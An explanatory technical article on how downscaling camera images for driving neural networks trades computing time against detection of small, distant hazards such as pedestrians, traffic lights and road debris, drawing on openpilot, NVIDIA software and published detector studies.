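# Downscaled camera images in driving systems: how limited computing time affects what a car detects

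## Why the network receives a smaller image than the camera takes

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use cameras to find lanes, vehicles, people, signs and signals. A neural network does most of this detection, often using a much smaller image than the camera recorded. The car's software first downscales the image, reducing it to fewer pixels, and may also crop out less important parts of the scene. The network's input resolution is the width and height of the image it receives. The scale factor is the input width divided by the width of the camera image. At a scale factor of 0.5, a 1920 × 1200 image becomes 960 × 600 and has a quarter as many pixels.

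Engineers shrink the camera image before it reaches the network to save computing time. A driving camera delivers a new image every few hundredths of a second, and the onboard computer often cannot process every pixel before the result is too old to use. Shrinking the image removes detail, which most affects objects that covered few pixels to begin with, such as a distant pedestrian or traffic light.

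Many driving networks are detectors, which draw a box around each object, assign it a class (car, pedestrian, traffic sign) and attach a confidence between 0 and 1. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If it boxes eight of the ten pedestrians on a street, recall is 80%. A detector that drew boxes everywhere would miss very little, so researchers also measure precision, the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall and runs from 0 to 100. Because AP summarizes results across many objects, good results on large, nearby cars can hide poor results on distant people.

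Latency is the time from capturing an image to having a usable output, and the deadline is the latest time that output can be ready. Published latencies are measured between different points, and many cover only the time the network takes to run. One of the widest measures is in *openpilot 0.9.9*, a 2025 release of the driver-assistance software that comma.ai sells with a windscreen-mounted device. This release estimates how long a car takes to reach the sideways acceleration openpilot commanded, which includes the computer's processing time, the steering actuator's delay and the lag of the steering.

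### One frame from exposure to steering

The camera sensor exposes and reads its rows one after another, producing a raw mosaic in which each pixel holds only one colour band. A processing step must then fill in the missing colours and adjust the brightness. The time and power this step takes depend on where it runs. Openpilot used to run it on the graphics processor (GPU), which also runs the neural networks. In March 2025, *commaai/openpilot v0.9.8* moved it to a dedicated image processor. According to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), a third-party study of the code, the move saved 10 ms of latency and half a watt.

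The software then resizes the image, often while making other corrections. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains that owners mount the openpilot device at different heights and angles. Its software therefore warps each picture to look as if a standard camera in a standard position had taken it. The same step crops away most of the outer picture.

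The network then runs, a step engineers call inference. In a modular system, it outputs a set of boxes. Further software merges overlapping boxes that belong to the same object and tracks each object from frame to frame, and a planner chooses a path around the objects. Openpilot instead uses an end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into a driving path. Its cameras and networks run 20 times a second. A separate control loop runs 100 times a second and converts the latest plan into steering and acceleration commands.

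Some of the delay before the car reacts does not come from computation. At 20 images a second, a pedestrian who steps into view just after one exposure may not appear in an image for almost 50 ms. The steering and brakes also need time to respond. Input resolution mainly affects inference time, so the benefit of changing it depends on how much of the total delay comes from inference and on what the network does during that step.

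Processing pixels takes up a minor part of the computing time in Alpamayo 1, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The model reads 16 images at a time, the four latest from each of four cameras, and writes out its reasoning in words before it plans a path. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this word-by-word generation takes 78.5% of inference time, most of which would remain with smaller images. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut the model's latency by up to 69% when it proposed several paths, by sharing one piece of reasoning among the paths and removing needless memory copies. Even so, preparing the inputs alone took about 0.25 s on their desktop machine, five times the interval between openpilot's frames.

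### What a pixel costs

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. For an output of height H and width W, a kernel of k × k weights, C_in input channels and C_out output channels, the number of multiplications is

H × W × k² × C_in × C_out.

Image size affects the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer only through the height and width of the layer's output. For example, a first layer with a 3 × 3 kernel that turns three colour channels into 32 feature channels needs 864 multiplications per output position. If it computes an output at every pixel, a 1920 × 1200 image has 2,304,000 positions and needs 1.99 billion multiplications, while a 960 × 600 image has 576,000 positions and needs 0.50 billion. Later layers work on coarser grids, but these shrink in proportion to the input, so the smaller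 image needs a quarter as many multiplications throughout the convolutional part of the network.

Chen and colleagues report that openpilot's entire backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, needed 0.65 billion operations per pass in 2022. Its input was packed into a grid of 256 × 128 positions. A 1920 × 1200 image packed the same way would fill a grid 17.6 times as large, so the device's smartphone processor would have to perform about 11.4 billion operations per pass.

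A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Jeon and colleagues report that Alpamayo uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels. At that size, a 1920 × 1200 image gives about 11,755 patches and a 960 × 600 image about 2,939. Most of the layers process each patch separately, so the smaller image cuts their computation by a factor of four. Full attention, the operation that relates patches to one another, compares every patch with every other, so the number of pairs falls by a factor of 16, from 138 million to 8.6 million.

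The overall saving lies between the saving on processing patches separately and the saving on attention. With N patches and d numbers per patch, a standard transformer block needs roughly 12Nd² multiplications for the separate processing and 2N²d for attention, so attention becomes the larger part once N exceeds 6d. Alpamayo's vision encoder uses 1,152 numbers per patch, so this happens at about 6,900 patches. In a block of that width with full attention, the larger image would need about 506 billion multiplications and the smaller about 67 billion, a ratio of 7.6. Many designs restrict attention to neighbouring patches, which keeps their computation nearly proportional to the number of patches.

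Running time rarely follows these ratios exactly, because a GPU takes time to start each operation regardless of image size, and a small image may leave part of the chip idle.

Processing full-resolution images can be too slow to be practical. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark for automotive chips and gives times for its reference code on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. SSD, a relatively small detector, took 592 ms to process one 3840 × 2160 image. DeepLabv3+, which assigns a class to every pixel, took 1,728 ms at the same size. BEVFormer-tiny has three times as many parameters as SSD but took 100 ms to process six 800 × 450 images, which together have about a quarter as many pixels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because the networks also differ. UniAD, an end-to-end model, took 614 ms on the same six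 images as BEVFormer-tiny.

The times are 99.9th percentiles, meaning that one run in a thousand took longer. Shojaei and colleagues chose this measure because a safety function has to meet its deadline even on slow runs. If images arrive 20 times a second and the system must finish each one before the next arrives, the deadline is 50 ms. SSD at full resolution takes almost twelve times that long. Overlapping the processing of successive images can help a computer keep up with the camera, but it doesn't shorten the delay between taking an image and getting its result.

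### Memory, power, heat and sharing

Shojaei and colleagues report that automotive chips have theoretical peaks of about 5 trillion to 1,000 trillion operations a second and draw tens to hundreds of watts. Few networks reach the peak, partly because data must move between the arithmetic units and memory. The 32-channel layer in the example above produces 147 MB of output for a 1920 × 1200 image at two bytes per number, and 37 MB for a 960 × 600 image. Both outputs are usually too large to store next to the arithmetic units. Writing the larger one to main memory and reading it back 20 times a second takes 5.9 GB/s of bandwidth, for one layer and one camera. Engineers merge layers to avoid some of these transfers, but a smaller image reduces the amount of data in all of them.

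Memory capacity is a separate limit, and shrinking images saves little memory when the network is large. Alpamayo needs about 23.7 GB, and its parameters take up 93% of that.

In 2022, openpilot's camera processing, driving network and display shared a GPU, and all three had to fit comfortably into a 50 ms window. That year *commaai/openpilot v0.8.14* introduced a bigger network that used two road-facing cameras instead of one. Comma.ai made room for it by speeding up the network's software and the camera processing, and slightly lowered the GPU's clock speed to offset the extra power use. Since 2025 the network that monitors the driver has also run on the GPU.

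Heat can reduce the computing time available while the car is driving. A processor that gets too hot slows itself down, so an input image small enough to process on time on a cool test bench may take too long in a hot car. In openpilot, this slowdown may cause lag and disengagement. Comma.ai's newer device, the comma four, could also heat past 75 °C when parked in direct sun, and the software then would not start driving. The company raised that threshold to 85 °C in April 2026 after concluding that the device's cooling was sufficient.

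### Input sizes in documented systems

NVIDIA published the image sizes for networks that it supplied to developers around 2020 (its *OpenRoadNet Workflow* is copyrighted 2019–2020). The camera took 1920 × 1208 images, roughly two megapixels. The *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes cropping the image for one version of the company's detector, then halving its width and height to 960 × 540. The *DriveNet* documentation for another release gives 960 × 480 for the front-camera model and 480 × 240 for the side-camera model. The front model received 20% as many pixels as the sensor recorded, and the side model 5%. Both had to find pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as cars. OpenRoadNet, which marked the road surface that the car could reach without a collision, took 480 × 272 images. NVIDIA labelled this software for test and development only, so the figures do not show what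 any car on sale used.

Openpilot, a product that people drive with, uses even smaller images. Chen and colleagues found that in 2022 its network took 512 × 256 images. The software rearranged each image into six 256 × 128 planes, four for brightness and two for colour. This step kept all of the image's brightness detail. Comma.ai's code still defined a 512 × 256 model image in 2024.

The current size is less certain. *openpilot 0.11*, released in March 2026, introduced a driving network that comma.ai trained inside a world model, a second network that generates driving video. The generated video has two camera views of 256 × 128 each. The *Codebase Analysis* lists the same size for the input of the network in the car, but comma.ai's release notes give it only for the generated video, and the older packed planes were also 256 × 128. Each view therefore has either 32,768 pixels or, if 256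 × 128 is the size of a packed plane, 131,072. That is 1.4% or 5.7% of a 1920 × 1200 image. According to the same analysis, the driver-monitoring network on the same device takes a 1440 × 960 brightness image, which has far more pixels than either road view.

The computing needed for training may be another reason the road images are so small. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025), the comma.ai paper behind this training method, describes downscaling video to 256 × 128 before the world model processes it. The production version learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving and generates only about 12 frames a second on each GPU. Larger images would take more computation per frame.

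Carmakers publish little about the input sizes of their 2025 and 2026 systems, so the other recent figures come from research and open-source models. *World4Drive* (2025) and *MORE* (2026) are research planners, and Hugging Face's *tensorrt vad* page describes an end-to-end model for Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The Autoware Foundation's *METEOR for Autoware* (September 2026) is a reference network that performs twelve tasks at once, including detection, traffic-light recognition and path planning.

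| Model | Cameras | Network input (width × height) | Pixels per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *World4Drive*, six-camera version | 6 | 640 × 360 each | 1,382,400 |
| Autoware's VAD model | 6 | 640 × 384 each | 1,474,560 |
| *MORE* | 3 | 1024 × 256 for all three, stitched together | 262,144 |
| METEOR | 8 | 768 × 432 each | 2,654,208 |

A research paper's use of small images is weak evidence about what a car's computer can handle. *MORE*, for example, uses 1024 × 256 images because an earlier planner, Transfuser, used that size, and keeping it makes results easier to compare.

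METEOR is more informative about onboard limits because its developers timed it on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles. After they reduced the precision of its numbers and removed half the weights in its convolutional layers, it took a median of about 70 ms to process a set of eight images. The developers warn against using the model to control a vehicle on public roads. Together, the eight images have only 15% more pixels than one full-size 1920 × 1200 image. Eight full-size images would have 6.9 times as many pixels as the current set, and if the running time grew in proportion, each set would take nearly half a second. The real increase would probably be smaller, since part of the network works on an overhead map whose size does not depend on the camera images.

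## Working out how many pixels a hazard must cover

A car has to find a hazard before it gets too close to stop. The stopping distance therefore sets how far ahead the detector must work, and that range determines how many pixels the hazard will cover. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the stopping distance as

d = v²/(2a) + vL.

Here v is the car's speed in m/s, a is its deceleration in m/s², and L is the total delay in seconds between the camera capturing the hazard and the brakes taking hold. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is the distance the car covers before it starts to slow down. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the car needs 75 + 15 = 90 m to stop.

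The delay L also includes any wait for repeated detections. A system may require several in a row before it brakes hard, to avoid stopping for a false alarm. At 20 images a second, waiting for two more images adds 0.1 s, or 3 m of travel at this speed.

A deceleration of 6 m/s² is slightly cautious for a dry road. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives a braking distance of 56 m for an average family car at 100 km/h, or about 6.9 m/s². Tyres grip less in the wet. If the deceleration halves to 3 m/s², the braking distance in the example doubles to 150 m and the total stopping distance rises to 165 m. *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, in Britain's Highway Code, puts wet stopping distances at no less than double the dry ones, which would mean at least 180 m.

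Published range requirements depend heavily on assumptions about braking and reaction time. Arbez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptor*, a paper that presents a set of thermal and colour driving images, assume that a car at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at 50 m, which allows almost no reaction time and implies braking at about 7.7 m/s². Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, assume braking at half the acceleration of gravity and a 1 s reaction, which gives 46 m at 60 km/h and would give about 106 m at 100 km/h. A pedestrian at 106 m covers less than half as many pixels as one at 50 m, so these assumptions can matter as much as halving the image.

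### From metres to pixels

In a simple camera model, light from the top and bottom of an object travels in straight lines through the centre of the lens and lands on the sensor behind it. The object and its image form two similar triangles, so the image's height divided by the focal length equals the object's height divided by its distance:

pixels = f × H / D.

H is the object's height or width, D is its distance in the same units, and f is the focal length measured in pixels. Engineers call the result the pixels on target. To get f, divide the lens's focal length by the spacing of the sensor's pixels, or calculate it from the image width W and the horizontal field of view θ:

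f = (W/2) / tan(θ/2).

A camera with a 60° horizontal field of view and a 1920-pixel-wide image has a focal length of 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels. A 1.7 m pedestrian at 100 m then covers about 28 pixels from head to foot, and a traffic-light lens 0.3 m across covers about 5 pixels at the same distance.

Downscaling multiplies f by the scale factor. At a factor of 0.5, the pedestrian covers 14 pixels and the light 2.5. Cropping leaves f unchanged because it removes the edges of the picture without shrinking the rest.

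The simple model fits narrow lenses best. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025) instead divides the image's pixels equally among the degrees of the view. The two methods differ by less than 2% for the paper's 25° lens, but by about 10% at 60°. For a wide lens, an engineer should measure the pixels per degree in the part of the image where the hazard will appear.

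Solving the projection rule for distance gives the detection range for a chosen minimum n, with scale factor s:

range = s × f × H / n.

If a detector needs 20 pixels to find a 1.7 m pedestrian, its range is about 141 m with full-size images and 71 m with half-size images. With the braking and delay assumed above, a car on a dry road can stop within 141 m from about 138 km/h and within 71 m from about 95 km/h. On a wet road, with braking at 3 m/s², these speeds fall to about 100 and 69 km/h.

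### How few pixels a detector can use

The 20-pixel figure comes from work on thermal cameras, which record heat instead of reflected light. Jobert and colleagues, from the thermal-sensor maker LYNRED and the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, use it as a conservative rule for pedestrians, who usually stand out well in thermal images. To test it, they recorded a woman, a man, a cyclist and a man with a dog at different distances by day, at dusk and at night. The network's average confidence stayed above 80% out to 90 m with a 320 × 240 camera and 140 m with a 640 × 480 one. They calculated that people covered about 10 pixels at the first distance and 15 at the second.

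The detector worked with fewer than 20 pixels, but the minimum differed between two cameras filming the same kinds of target. An average confidence of 80% doesn't mean the network found 80% of the people. A colour camera may need more pixels at night, because a pedestrian in dark clothes can have almost no contrast with the road.

The design of the network can change the minimum number of pixels a traffic light must cover. In *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection*, Müller and Dietmayer (2018) adapted SSD, which starts from a grid of preset boxes and adjusts those that roughly match an object. In the layer they used, the boxes were 16 pixels apart, so a small light could fall between them. They calculated that boxes must be no more than 1.7 pixels apart to guarantee enough overlap with a light 5 pixels wide. Adding boxes cut the average miss rate from 4.6% to 1.7% without enlarging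 the image.

Müller and Dietmayer's adapted network found some traffic lights 5 pixels wide or less, but recall kept rising with width up to about 10 pixels. The miss rate fell steadily as they increased the training data from a quarter of their set to all of it, with no sign of levelling off. Small lights were hard to tell from cars' rear lamps without the surrounding scene, so the pixels around an object matter too.

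In many real images, traffic lights are less than ten pixels wide. *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018) gives a median width of 8.6 pixels for the lights in the Bosch Small Traffic Lights dataset, whose images are 1280 × 720. At a scale factor of 0.5, the median would be 4.3 pixels.

Road debris is harder to define by class, because almost anything can fall off a lorry. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that detects any surface rising from the road, using the small differences between images from two side-by-side cameras. It detected obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 m, which are about 6 pixels high at the cameras' focal length of 2,300 pixels. Downscaling mainly harmed detection of the smallest, most distant objects. The 6-pixel minimum applies to a method that measures shape in stereo, and a network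 that uses a single image may need more.

Early pedestrian benchmarks show that detection can fall steeply as pedestrians get smaller in the image. *Too Far to See?* (2017) describes the Caltech benchmark, which groups pedestrians by height into near (80 pixels or taller), medium (30 to 80) and far (30 or less). One detector of the time had an average miss rate of 3.3% on near pedestrians and 60.5% on the medium and far groups together. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) cites an earlier judgement that the medium group matters most for driving. Newer detectors do better on small objects, so those miss rates are out of date, but the size groups are still useful for reporting results.

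Labelling rules can hide a detector's failures on small objects. The main set of images labelled for Arbez and colleagues has no labels for objects less than 10 pixels high, so a test on it can't show how many smaller pedestrians a detector misses. For some of the simulations in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), Liu, Lian and colleagues labelled only cars that filled a box of at least 10 × 15 pixels, reasoning that a person could recognise a car of that size. The rule removed 24% of the cars from the data and raised the measured detection range, although the cameras were no better.

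Occlusion also raises the minimum, because the projection rule gives the height of a whole person, but a parked car may hide the legs and hips. If only 30% of a 28-pixel pedestrian is visible, about 8 rows of pixels remain.

Even for one detector, range may not shrink in proportion to the image. Hao, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects*, found that cutting image height from 1024 to 720 lines reduced reliable pedestrian range from 40 m to 10 m, whereas the projection rule predicts 28 m. An engineer can use the rule to reject a camera that clearly has too few pixels, but must test the actual detector to establish that a camera has enough.

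### Blur, exposure and the pixel count

The projection rule gives the number of pixels an object covers, regardless of how much detail they contain. Liu and colleagues simulated sensors of the same physical size with pixels from 6 µm down to 1.5 µm across, and trained a separate network for each. The distance at which AP for cars fell to 50 varied by a factor of two across the designs, from 55 to 110 m. At a given distance, a car spans four times as many of the smallest pixels as of the largest, so if detection required a fixed minimum number of pixels, the range would have varied by a factor of four.

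Exposure changed the range even when the pixel count stayed the same. In bright scenes with 3 µm pixels, the best exposure time gave a range of about 140 m, while one a hundred times longer gave 125 m and one ten times shorter gave 100 m. In dim scenes, the best exposure gave about 130 m and poor choices gave 35 m or less. Overexposed areas of an image are featureless white, and underexposed areas are mostly noise. Setting the exposure for the whole scene can make this worse, because a bright sky leads to a short exposure that hides cars in shadow.

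A long exposure can also smear the image when the car turns. If the car turns at 10° a second, a 12 ms exposure smears distant objects by about 3.5 pixels in the 60° example camera, where the traffic light at 100 m is 5 pixels wide.

The lens also limits detail, because light spreads as it passes through the aperture and even a perfect lens turns a point into a small spot. Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest that this spot should span about four pixels. By their formula, pixels smaller than about 2.2 µm add little detail at f/3.4 in green light. In simulated images with 3.45 µm pixels, they found no significant difference in detection between apertures from f/1.8 to f/3.4. However, only about 1% of their labelled objects were 23 pixels or smaller, so the experiment is weakest for small objects, which matter most here.

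Mild blur may do little harm on average. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred simulated driving images until the finest pattern that kept half its contrast was about twice as coarse. Detection performance stayed within 2% for all three networks tested. Results for all objects combined can hide a loss on small ones, so this is weak evidence that distant pedestrians would still be detected as well.

*Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) argues that the windscreen and the camera form one optical system, which engineers can't assess fully by measuring each part alone. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023), defocus affected networks more than astigmatism did. Rain on the glass adds local distortion. Jobert and colleagues found that a single drop wider than about 3 mm, placed in front of a pedestrian, lowered the colour-camera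 network's confidence from over 95% to below 80%.

Blur also changes how much detail downscaling removes. If the lens has already smeared fine detail across two pixels, shrinking the image to half size removes less than it would with a sharp camera. A test of downscaling should therefore use images from the camera and windscreen that the car will have.

### Wide and narrow lenses

Changing the lens changes how many pixels a hazard covers, but not how many pixels the network has to process. The table applies the projection rule to three cameras with 1920-pixel-wide images. It assumes a 1.7 m pedestrian and a 20-pixel minimum.

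| Horizontal view | Focal length in pixels | Pedestrian at 100 m | Range at full size | Range at half size | Width visible 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 554 | 9 px | 47 m | 24 m | 35 m |
| 60° | 1,663 | 28 px | 141 m | 71 m | 12 m |
| 30° | 3,583 | 61 px | 305 m | 152 m | 5 m |

The 30° camera at half size has a longer range than the 60° camera at full size, but at 10 m its view extends less than 3 m to either side of its centre line, so it could miss a child about to step off the kerb. Jobert and colleagues report the same trade-off for a real sensor 640 pixels wide. A 1.8 m pedestrian reaches 20 pixels at 69 m with a 50° view and at 102 m with a 32° view. They recommend pairing a wide colour camera with a narrower thermal one. Some cars carry a separate telephoto camera for distant objects.

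### Range and pixels at two speeds

The final table combines the stopping distance with the projection rule for the 60° camera. It assumes a 0.5 s delay and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one. The pedestrian is 1.7 m tall, the traffic-light lens 0.3 m wide and the debris 0.2 m high. The wet-road ranges also apply to a car that brakes gently for a red light on a dry road.

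At 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a dry road, the pedestrian covers 54 pixels in a half-size image and the debris covers 6. At 30 m/s, the pedestrian covers only 16 pixels at half size. Jobert and colleagues' thermal detector still worked in that range, but 16 pixels is below the minimum set by their conservative rule. The light covers less than 3 pixels, far below the width at which recall levelled off for Müller and Dietmayer's detector.

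At 30 m/s, debris is a problem even in the full-size image, where it covers about 4 pixels. To match the 6 pixels in Pinggera and colleagues' result at 90 m, the camera would need a focal length of 2,700 pixels. With an image 1,920 pixels wide, that means narrowing the view to about 39° and processing the image at full size.

| Hazard | Speed | Range needed, dry | Pixels, full / half size | Range needed, wet | Pixels, full / half size |
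|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15 m/s | 26 m | 108 / 54 | 45 m | 63 / 31 |
| Pedestrian | 30 m/s | 90 m | 31 / 16 | 165 m | 17 / 9 |
| Traffic-light lens | 15 m/s | 26 m | 19 / 9.5 | 45 m | 11 / 5.5 |
| Traffic-light lens | 30 m/s | 90 m | 5.5 / 2.8 | 165 m | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| Road debris | 15 m/s | 26 m | 13 / 6.3 | 45 m | 7.4 / 3.7 |
| Road debris | 30 m/s | 90 m | 3.7 / 1.8 | 165 m | 2.0 / 1.0 |

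## What shrinking does to detections

Halving the width and height of a driving image can make a detector lose most of its accuracy on small objects but very little on large ones. Thavamani, Li and colleagues measured this in *FOVEA* (2021) on Argoverse-HD, a set of 1920 × 1200 videos filmed from a car. The paper proposes a way of warping images and uses plain downscaling as the baseline. They used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one, and retrained it on driving images at each input size.

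| AP after retraining | Scale 0.5 | Scale 0.75 | Scale 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 24.2 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Small objects | 4.9 | 11.6 | 16.8 |
| Medium objects | 29.0 | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| Large objects | 50.9 | 53.3 | 53.6 |
| Traffic lights | 23.3 | 30.8 | 38.7 |
| Stop signs | 19.3 | 29.8 | 36.7 |
| People | 22.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 |
| Cars | 43.7 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| Buses | 44.6 | 44.1 | 44.7 |
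| Bicycles | 5.9 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Latency on a desktop GPU | 51 ms | 87 ms | 135 ms |

Objects are usually classed as small if they cover less than 32 × 32 pixels of the original image and large if they cover more than 96 × 96. Overall AP fell by 27% between full and half size, but it fell by 71% for small objects and only 5% for large ones.

The overall score is the unweighted mean of eight class scores, so buses count as much as people. The score for buses did not fall, while traffic lights and stop signs together account for almost half of the drop in the overall score. Each class score also combines near and far objects, so even the score for cars does not fully show the loss of distant ones. In one of the paper's example images, the detector found distant cars when the image was full size but missed them when it was half size.

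Retraining recovered only part of the loss. The detector was first trained on everyday photographs, and its small-object AP was then 2.8 at half size and 14.4 at full size. Retraining raised both scores by about two points, so the gap did not narrow. The half-size score for traffic lights rose more, from 13.9 to 23.3, but was still far below the full-size score.

### Pedestrian distance and image compression

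Hao and colleagues tested how the effect of shrinking images depends on distance. They modified YOLOv5, a fast detector, to skip its coarsest detection levels when the image was small, and trained it on a mixture of image sizes. On TJU, a set of images mostly more than 2,000 lines high, cutting the height and width each to a quarter lowered AP for pedestrians and riders from 77.7 to 58.2.

The distance test used EuroCity, a set of 1920 × 1024 street images that includes the distance to each person, and sorted pedestrians into 10 m bands. Recall fell with distance at every image size, but more slowly in larger images. The drop in reliable range from 40 m to 10 m, which the projection rule did not predict, depends partly on the definition of "reliable" as at least 77% recall at 80% precision. If recall declines slowly with distance, a modest loss at every distance can shift the point where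 it falls below 77% by tens of metres.

Compression did much less harm than shrinking. It keeps every pixel but stores the image less exactly, and Hao and colleagues could roughly halve the file size before detection suffered. For TJU images, shrinking to half size was better only when files had to be smaller than about 0.1 MB. Compression helps with storage and transmission, but it doesn't reduce the network's computing time because the network still has to process every pixel.

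### Results from newer detectors

Recent small detectors show a similar pattern. In *Enhancing Small Object Detection in Resource-Constrained ARAS*, Kaundanya, Cesar and colleagues (2025) studied rider assistance for e-scooters and similar vehicles, whose computers are weaker than a car's. They trained YOLOv8-nano separately at three input sizes and tested it on KITTI, a set of images from a car's front camera.

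| AP on KITTI | 160 × 160 | 320 × 320 | 640 × 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.0 | 11.3 | 47.4 |
| Medium objects | 7.3 | 32.0 | 60.1 |
| Large objects | 40.0 | 62.7 | 73.8 |

Shrinking images from 640 to 320 pixels reduced AP by 76% for small objects and 15% for large ones. Thavamani and colleagues used different data and scoring, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a newer detector design clearly did not remove the problem.

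Larger recent detectors have improved on small objects but still detect them less well than large ones. *Reviving the Discarded High-Resolution Feature for Transformer-Based Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives results for SODA-D, a set of traffic scenes with many small objects. SODA-D's size bands run from 0–12 pixels to 32–45 pixels, as listed in *Purifying, Labeling, and Utilizing* (2025). Faster R-CNN scored 13.9 in the smallest band and 43.2 in the largest. The best of the new detectors scored 21.4 and 55.0, with a smaller input. Its score in the smallest band was 39% of its score in the largest, compared with 32% for Faster R-CNN, but the difference between the two bands grew from 29.3 to 33.6 points.

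That comparison is between objects of different sizes, not the same objects before and after shrinking. Researchers often avoid shrinking SODA-D images. *MAFE R-CNN* (2025) describes cutting them, at roughly 4000 × 3000 pixels, into 800 × 800 patches. The improvement also takes time. On a V100 GPU, Wang and colleagues' best detector took 655 ms to process an aerial image, about thirteen times the 50 ms between frames at 20 images a second.

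The benefit of a larger input also varies between current networks. *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation* (2026) tested 15 models on orchard images at input sizes of 640 and 960 pixels. The gain depended on the model's generation and size, and larger models tended to gain less. An engineer therefore can't assume that the loss measured on one detector applies to another.

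### Why small objects disappear inside the network

A detector shrinks the image again during processing. Its layers produce feature maps, which are grids whose cells each summarize a patch of the image. The stride is the distance between neighbouring cells, in input pixels. According to *YOLO12-MambaScan* (2026), YOLO12 detects objects at strides of 8, 16 and 32, and objects smaller than about 10 × 10 pixels can lose their distinguishing detail before the stride reaches 8. When an object is smaller than a cell, the cell's numbers also describe the background.

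A finer grid would help, but it requires more computation. For a 640 × 640 input, *YOLO26-RD* (2026) reports 6,400 candidate positions at stride 8, 1,600 at stride 16 and 400 at stride 32. A stride-4 level would add 25,600. Wang and colleagues found that feeding the finest feature map directly into one transformer detector raised its computation from 354 billion to 3,058 billion operations. Their method extracts detail from that map more selectively and needs 408 billion.

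The grid also determines how many chances the detector has to find an object, because many YOLO detectors learn from grid cells whose centres fall inside the object's box. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, 100 m from the 60° example camera, has a box about 28 pixels tall and 8 wide in the full-size image. That box always contains at least three centres of the stride-8 grid. At half size, the box is about 14 pixels tall and 4 wide. The columns of centres are 8 pixels apart, so about half the time the box falls between them and contains no centre.

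Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, point out that an object with no cell centre inside its box contributes nothing to training. YOLO26 corrects this by temporarily enlarging small boxes when it chooses which cells to train on them. In the example, it would treat the 4-pixel width as 16 pixels, which guarantees at least two centres. The correction can't restore detail that shrinking removed.

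Even when the network responds to a small object, it may give the box a low confidence score. The system discards boxes below a threshold, so a weak detection can become a miss. In their distance test, Hao and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.36 for full-size images and 0.23 for half-size ones to get the same precision. Keeping 0.36 for the smaller images would have discarded some correct detections. Engineers should reset the threshold whenever they change the input size.

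### How the errors show up

The simplest error that shrinking can cause is a missed object. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) reports that recall, the share of labelled objects detected, rose from 31% to 42% when the input size increased from 320 to 640 pixels. The detector still missed more than half of the objects at the larger size, so low resolution was not the only cause.

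Shrinking the image can make the detector miss an object until the car gets closer. With the 20-pixel rule and the 60° camera, halving the image's width and height reduces the distance at which a pedestrian is first detected from 141 m to 71 m. At 30 m/s, that is 2.3 s later. A frame-by-frame score can look acceptable even when the warning came too late, because it includes all the later frames in which the pedestrian was detected. Recording the distance at which each object is first detected reveals the delay.

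Near the limit of its range, a detector may find an object in one frame and lose it in the next. This flicker adds delay if the system waits for repeated detections before braking. Suppose that it needs three in a row and finds the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. The average wait is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ frames.

For p = 0.9, the average wait is 3.7 frames, or 0.19 s at 20 images a second. For p = 0.5, it is 14 frames, or 0.7 s, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 21 m. Consecutive real frames look alike, so detections and misses tend to come in runs and the actual wait varies more.

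*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) uses a similar model to plan cameras for road junctions. It measures recall as a function of an object's area at the network's input size, then removes each road user from each simulated frame with the probability that the detector would miss an object of that area. A carmaker could use the same method to estimate how a smaller input would affect the rest of the driving software.

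Lost detail also causes detectors to assign the wrong class. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a detector that boxed the same truck twice, once as a truck with 64% confidence and once as a car with 75%. The researchers had lowered the confidence threshold to 50% to recover missed objects, so a lower threshold can replace missed objects with wrong classes.

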